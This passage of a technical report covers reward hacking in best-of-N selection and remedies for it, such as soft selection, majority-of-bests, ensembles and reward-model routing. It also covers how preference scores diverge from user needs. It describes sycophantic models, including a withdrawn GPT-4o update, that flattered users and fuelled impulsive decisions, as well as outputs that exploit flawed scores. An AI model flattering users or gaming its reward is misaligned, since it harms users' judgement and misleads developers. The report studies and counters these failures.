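Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the system favours high scores. If three candidates score 5, 4 and 2, their chances of being picked are 55%, 33% and 12% with $\lambda$ = 0.5, and 88%, 12% and 0.2% with $\lambda$ = 2. A value of zero gives a random pick, and a very large value gives ordinary best-of-N.

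In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose $\lambda$ or N. They proved that, under mild conditions, the expected true value from best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, a developer can find the peak with a simple search.

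For soft best-of-N, the developer searches for the $\lambda$ at which score and true value are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. Below this $\lambda$, higher-scoring outputs are still better on average, so raising it would help, while above it they are worse on average. The developer needs true scores for a sample of outputs, for instance from a more expensive scoring model, but only has to collect them once.

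Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They used scores that were correct except among the top-scoring few, where they reversed the order. When only the top 5% were wrong, tuned soft selection gave a true value about 10% higher than best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. That threshold is plausible, since 50 candidates have a 92% chance of including at least one of the top 5%. Tuning also avoided the decline in true value with trained reward models. When a reward model's scores always conflicted with true value, the best setting was to pick at random.

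Soft selection helps less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and instructions. It compared ordinary best-of-N with four softer settings, using 75 candidates on 60 cases and repeating each ten times. No setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, so the paper calls soft selection a modest remedy.

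Soft selection also gives little protection against an output whose score is far above the rest. With $\lambda$ = 2, a candidate that scores 3 points higher than the only other candidate is chosen 99.8% of the time. Converting scores to percentiles first, as Khalaf and colleagues do in their tuning method, limits such gaps.

### Taking the most frequent winner

When many candidates share the same final answer, a system can avoid relying on one exceptional score. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, run best-of-N many times on random subsets of the candidates and return the answer that wins most often:

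1. The generator writes N solutions, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system draws a random subset of $m$ solutions, where the same solution can appear more than once, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. It repeats this step thousands of times and returns the most frequent answer.

Suppose the highest-scoring of 64 candidates gives a wrong answer that no other candidate gives. Ordinary best-of-N always returns that answer. With subsets of eight, that candidate appears in only 1 − (63/64)⁸, or about 12%, of the subsets. If most of the other high-scoring candidates give the right answer, the right answer wins overall. The size of the wrong answer's lead doesn't matter, because only its rank counts.

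The subsets have to be much smaller than the full set of N candidates. If the subset size $m$ equals N, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of subsets and is chosen from each of them, so the method would always return the same answer as best-of-N. Setting $m$ to roughly the square root of N worked well. The method requires no extra generation or scoring.

The table shows its accuracy with 128 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The weighted vote sums the scores of all solutions that reach each answer.

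| Test | Best-of-N | Most common answer | Weighted vote | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Across three generators, two reward models and five tests, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations. Its largest gain on MATH-500 was 11.4 points, for a Llama model with the reward model ArmoRM, but a weighted vote did equally well there. Much of the benefit over best-of-N therefore comes from using agreement among the candidates, which a weighted vote also does.

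The method does worse than best-of-N when a wrong answer wins most often, because it then returns that answer nearly every time, while best-of-N might have picked a right one by chance. It also loses some of the benefit of a large N when right answers are rare but the reward model is accurate, since most small subsets won't contain a right answer. It can't choose between essays or pictures, because hardly any two candidates give the same answer.

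### Combining several scoring models

If scoring models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Suppose $k$ scoring models each have noise with variance $v$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $c$. The variance of the average error is

$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With the noise from the earlier example, one scoring model's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with true value. Averaging the scores of four such models raises this to 0.83 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four raises it to only 0.69, and adding more models can't raise it above 0.73. Averaging also can't prevent overoptimisation if all the models overrate the same flawed outputs.

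*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments showing that combining the scores of several models conservatively can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when the training labels are noisy. Groups of scoring models work better when their base models were pretrained separately than when they share a base model and differ only in later training. But even models with separately pretrained base models share some failures, so combining their scores doesn't eliminate overoptimisation.

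Adding more scoring models can also make the choice worse. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the published scores of the 50 top-ranked reward models on 400 prompts sampled from RewardBench 2. For each prompt, it converted the four responses' scores into shares that add up to 100%, and counted the prompt as passed if the one good response's share was above 50%.

| Method | Prompts passed |
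|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 87.2% |
| Average of the top 2 | 87.4% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.9% |
| Average of all 50 | 51.5% |
| One reward model picked at random for each prompt | 78.4% |
| One reward model picked by GPT-5.1 for each prompt | 90.4% |
| A reward model that passes, whenever there is one | 93.5% |

Weak members can't easily explain the result for all 50, since a reward model picked at random passed far more often. A more likely cause is that the models score on different scales. A reward model whose scores range from −30 to 30 has far more influence on an average than one whose scores range from −1 to 1, whether or not it is more accurate. The pass mark may also exaggerate the drop. If the good response's average score is 0.5 above each of the three others, it comes first but gets a share of only 35%, so the prompt counts as failed. Developers who want to average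 scoring models should put the scores on a common scale and check that each added model improves the choice.

### Switching between scoring models

A system can instead choose a scoring model for each prompt, much as a router chooses a generator. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 read the prompt, the responses and a description of each reward model, then picked the reward model it judged most likely to be right. This beat the best single reward model by 3.2 points, or about 13 prompts. Using GPT-4o to choose beat it by only 1 point. Each choice requires a call to a large language model, which could have judged the responses itself.

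Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, use a much smaller router to choose among four reward models. Given a prompt and two responses, the router predicts which reward model is most likely to score the better response higher. It is first trained on human-labelled pairs on which the reward models disagree, then updated as the generator trains on the chosen reward models' preferences. The router adds randomness to its estimates so that it doesn't settle on one reward model too early, with less randomness for those it has already tried often.

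On new pairs from the same source as its training data, the router chose correctly 90.3% of the time, versus 83.2% for a majority vote and 81.4% for the best single reward model. On pairs from RewardBench 2, a different source, its lead over the best single reward model shrank to 0.3 points (87.9% versus 87.6%). Both tests left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong. A generator trained with the full method solved 75.7% of GSM8K problems, versus 74.5% for the best single reward model and 74.2% for a majority vote.

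Neither study tested whether switching between scoring models delays the decline as N grows. Switching won't help if all the available scoring models overrate the same flawed outputs.

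## How do a scoring model's preferences come apart from what users need?

A scoring model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still pick the wrong answer, because those choices may not match what users need. Four gaps can open between the two:

| What training comparisons usually record | What users need | Example of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Approval straight after reading | A good result later | Advice that flatters someone into a worse quarrel |
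| The average rater's taste | An answer that suits this user | A beginner's explanation for an expert |
| Which answer is better | An answer good enough to use | The most polite of four wrong opening times |
| Opinions of older models' answers to older requests | Sound judgement of today's answers | A fluent mistake that older models never made |

Collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't close any of these gaps. A standard accuracy test may also miss them, because its labels usually come from the same kind of comparison.

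### Approval now and benefit later

Flattering advice is a clear case of people approving of something that doesn't help them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading language models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed for a conflict, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

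The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The last two columns compare the effects of approving replies with those of disapproving ones:

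| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed over eight turns | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants still rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Neither a cooler tone nor a statement that an AI had written the reply reduced the effect on their judgement.

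The experiments had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The main results also measure what participants said they would do, not what they did, and nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Even so, a scoring model trained on these ratings would learn to pick the approving reply, which would add to the tendency of reward models to agree with users' mistakes.

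OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody knows how much the ratings contributed.

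Before its release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The company has since promised to add one, and to block releases over such concerns even when user trials go well.

Other developers have deliberately made engagement the goal. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, trained a scoring model on records of its users' behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways of labelling a response as engaging. In the simplest, a response counted as engaging if the user sent another message, even if that message was a complaint. Under another, a response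 counted as bad if the user asked for a new one.

The app then used best-of-N, with four candidates in the early tests. In trials with groups of 10,000 new users, selection made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Longer conversations may well be better in an entertainment app, but on a help desk they often mean that the first answer failed.

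Asking people to rate a service again later can show whether their early approval was deserved. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

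One chatbot had trained on preferences expressed straight after a conversation, and the other on preferences expressed after seeing a simulated outcome:

| Preferences used in training | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating, out of 5 | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have slightly favoured the worse chatbot. Both chatbots learned directly from the preferences, without a separate scoring model. In simulations that used one, training on immediate preferences raised satisfaction while users' purchases got worse. A language model supplied all the training preferences, so the study doesn't show how much real shoppers' ratings would have misled the chatbot.

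### Should stated preferences decide?

There is a serious argument for deferring to what people say they prefer. They know their own purposes, and a developer who overrules them may be imposing its own values or protecting its own interests. Someone who describes a quarrel may want comfort rather than a judgment about who was right, and people can dispute that judgment. Cheng and colleagues took their judgments from Reddit users, whose norms the person asking for advice may not share, although the results held up when they used other raters.

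A preference deserves less deference when it rests on a mistake. In the shopping experiment, the same people gave the high ratings first and the low ones later, so the lower ratings didn't depend on anyone else's values. Participants in the flattery experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "honest", which suggests they hadn't knowingly chosen comfort over candour. Advice about a quarrel also affects the other person involved, who never gets to rate it.

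Later judgements aren't a perfect guide either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences shifted over several sessions. For some participants, models trained on their earlier answers became worse at predicting their later ones. These shifts may come from reflection or just inconsistency. People may also lack the information to judge advice later. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising, for example, they may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

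Immediate preferences probably deserve the most weight on qualities people can judge as they read, such as tone and level of detail. A later judgement or an independent check deserves more weight when an answer makes factual claims or affects other people.

### The average rater and the particular user

Deferring to users also means deciding which users to defer to. Suppose that 60% of users value answer A at 10, answer B at 0 and a compromise, C, at 7. The other 40% value A at 0, B at 10 and C at 7. The average value is 7 for C, 6 for A and 4 for B. But A wins 60% of the votes against either B or C, so a scoring model trained on votes scores A highest, even though A is worthless to 40% of users. C is the best single answer for everyone, but each user would get 10 instead of 7 if the answer were chosen for them individually.

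*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring models can recognise what suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the asker's wishes and the second kind about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4.5 for factual accuracy.

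The best scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash used as a judge, picked the right answer for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the topic. In the main test, the scoring models had no information about the user beyond the question. Their correct choices must therefore reflect either an overlap between what that user wanted and what most people want, or a difference in general quality. The answers did differ somewhat in quality. On questions about society, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the others averaged 4.30.

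Giving a scoring model information about the user can make it less accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave ordinary reward models a user's raw history, accuracy fell because the models had never trained on such histories. Five scoring models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, below the best general judge. However, the data had only one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several.

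A scoring model can also fail when the request itself states the preference. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying their formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then had language models rewrite each prompt in four ways, each suited to one of the answers. For example, one version asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation to use in a community safety workshop for teenagers.

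The best of 24 scoring models picked the more suitable answer in 70% of pairs and the most suitable of four answers 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If its errors were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would imply 34% on sets of four (0.7³), so the errors must cluster on certain prompts. Some of these errors may be faults in the labels, since people checked only a fifth of the data. Missing information can't be the main explanation, because the request described what the user wanted.

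Scoring models can also misjudge which answers are culturally appropriate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested scoring models on 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, each with one culturally appropriate answer and three others. The best model overall, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model used as a judge, averaged 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. A reward model based on Llama had the highest English score among the top ten, 77.5%, but scored only 64.3% in Vietnamese, so a developer who tested it only in English would badly overestimate how well it works in Vietnamese.

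The scoring models did worst on questions about values. Most relied more on surface features, such as the language of an answer or an explicit cultural label, than on whether the content suited the culture. Scores on the new test predicted which models would choose well among 16 answers on other cultural tasks, while scores on a translated version of RewardBench predicted this poorly. Even a model with a perfect score would still misjudge what some users need, because people within one culture also want different things.

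### The best available answer and an acceptable one

Suppose someone asks when a local pharmacy closes, and a generator without access to that information invents four different times. People comparing the answers may prefer the clearest one, and a scoring model can learn to pick it, but the comparisons don't record that all four are useless. Each prompt's scores also include an arbitrary constant, so even a very low score doesn't mean that an answer is bad.

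The remedy is to let people reject every candidate. Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, gives the choice to reject a fixed score of 0, which makes the probability that a person picks answer $i$

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, for the choice to reject. Two pairs of answers with the same difference in score can now lead to very different results:

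| Scores of the two answers | First preferred in a forced choice | First chosen | Second chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% | 50.7% | 18.6% | 30.7% |
| −1.5 and −2.5 | 73% | 17.1% | 6.3% | 76.6% |

A positive score now means that a person would accept the answer more often than reject it. The standard can vary between prompts, since people may tolerate a small error in a story but not in a medicine dose. Developers have sometimes discarded cases where people rejected every answer, which removes evidence about what people find acceptable. They also shouldn't change the proportion of such cases to balance the dataset, because a score of zero would then no longer mark the point where people are equally likely to accept or reject an answer.

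The system can then decline to answer, ask the user for more detail or pass the request to a person. Suppose that an acceptable answer saves a company $4, an unacceptable one costs it $20, and passing the request to an employee costs $2. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable, giving it is worth $4p-20(1-p)$ dollars on average. This is better than passing the request to an employee when $p$ is above 75%, which corresponds to a score above ln 3, or about 1.10.

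That threshold is right for a single answer, but too low for the best of many, which is more likely to be an overrated one, especially on prompts where good answers are rare. Rho raises the threshold $\tau_N$ with the number of candidates so that

$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of single answers to hard prompts that score at or below $s$. If 90% of such answers score 0 or less, one answer has a 10% chance of passing. To keep the same 10% chance for the best of 16, the threshold has to rise to the score that 99.3% of single answers fall below.

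Rho tested this on film reviews, using a small generator and a sentiment model in place of human judgement. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable answers that the system accepted rose from 104 to 210. Drawing the 32 candidates in two batches and applying the higher thresholds cut that number to 63. The system also accepted fewer acceptable answers, 1,053 instead of 1,539, so a product would need a good fallback for the rest. The test was small, and real people's standards are less consistent than a sentiment model's.

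People's standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had stayed the same. Voters called both answers bad in an average of 17.1% of votes, and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among repeat voters, whom the researchers identified by network address. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024. A scoring model trained on old rejections would therefore probably accept too many answers, even if it still ranked them correctly.

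### Old comparisons, new generators and new uses

The rankings in that study may have stayed stable partly because the models didn't change. When generators change, a scoring model has to judge answers unlike those it trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training judges on answers from older, weaker generators and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult mathematics problems, the older generators were right 17% to 26% of the time and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same generator.

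On these problems, every judge was less accurate on the newer answers. Outdated training data was at least part of the reason, because training on the newer answers consistently improved accuracy on them. Stronger generators' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges trained on the newer answers did fairly well on older ones. The judges were also less accurate on new questions than on questions from their training data.

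Meta's records from a chat product show how quickly the problem can appear. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team repeatedly retrained its reward model, adding new human comparisons to the old ones. The table shows accuracy on four batches of comparisons from 2024:

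| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on the next batch. On comparisons from live conversations, it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Each retraining restored accuracy without harming results on older batches. But the September model did about as badly on the October batch as on the December one, so the drop looks more like a difference between batches than gradual ageing. The batches may have varied in their users and characters as well as in the generator.

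Even good human corrections can become outdated. *StalePO* (2026) describes translation companies that can't afford to pay people to correct a new set of translations each time they replace their model. Their existing corrections were made to an older model's output, so they are often worse than what the new model writes, except in the few respects where the new model is still weak. A scoring model that learned to prefer everything about those corrections could choose the worse translation.

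Changing the generator doesn't always cause problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a scoring model on answers from four language models, then used it unchanged to train a fifth. The scoring model's average score never exceeded the fifth model's true accuracy, even as that model's answers changed. The tasks had checkable answers and the trained model was small, so this is weaker evidence about advice or creative writing. In *EvoRS* (2026), which covers writing and role-play, answers that exploited the scores became more common when the scoring system was fixed and stayed rarer when it was updated during training.

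Users also find new uses for a product. OpenAI says that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before the GPT-4o update. A scoring model trained mostly on factual questions and writing tasks may have learned little about what makes such advice good.

### Detecting drift

Automatic monitoring can give an early warning of drift, a growing gap between the answers the scoring model scores highly and the answers users need. In their 2025 survey of reasoning tasks, Liu and colleagues recommend tracking the distribution of scores, how often the system rejects answers, how often different verifiers disagree, and which high-scoring answers have little independent support.

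Meta could have caught one failure by comparing win rates on two sets of prompts. According to the reward model, the twelfth version of its model beat the previous one on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. After release, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. These limits come from a handful of releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

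Automatic signals can't show whether users are better off, so people also need to review the answers the system chooses. A sample of all candidates would contain too few of the overrated answers that tend to be chosen. Reviewers can compare each chosen answer with a random candidate for the same prompt, without knowing which is which. With 400 such pairs a month, a fall in the chosen answers' success rate from 62% to 55% would only just be distinguishable from chance. People can also use these reviews to correct the scoring model's average scores, as they can when ranking whole models.

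Changes in a reward model's accuracy are easier to see when several people review each test pair. When Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs where three reviewers agreed, its accuracy stayed at 59.0% on labels from single reviewers but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed.

Reviewers' standards can also change, so some of the answers they see should stay the same from month to month. Suppose reviewers reject 20% of winning answers in January and 26% in June, while the share they reject from a fixed set of old answers rises from 18% to 23%. About 5 of the 6 points come from stricter reviewers rather than worse choices. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for changing standards, the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. If users have also become stricter, the developer may still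 need a higher threshold for acceptable answers.

Later outcomes can reveal harm that reviewers can't see in the text. A help desk could check whether customers return with the same problem within a week, and a coding product could check whether programmers later undo the chosen edit. The developer can separate the effect of selection from other changes by giving some users the highest-scoring answer and others a random candidate, then comparing the outcomes. Meta tests each release on randomly assigned users for seven days, but it measures engagement. A week may also be too short for some harms to appear. OpenAI's trial before the GPT-4o update gave a favourable result because it measured what users liked.

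When these checks find a problem, developers usually retrain the scoring model on new comparisons between the current generator's answers to current requests. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a scoring model predicts how much proposed changes will help. The system periodically tests some of the highest-rated proposals and adds the actual results to the scoring model's records. This identifies overrated proposals, but developers should also test some low-rated ones, since otherwise the scoring model can't learn which good proposals it has been rejecting.

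Retraining the scoring model helps only if the new labels capture what the old ones missed. If the labels again come from users rating answers right after reading them, the new model may just get better at predicting which answers flatter users.
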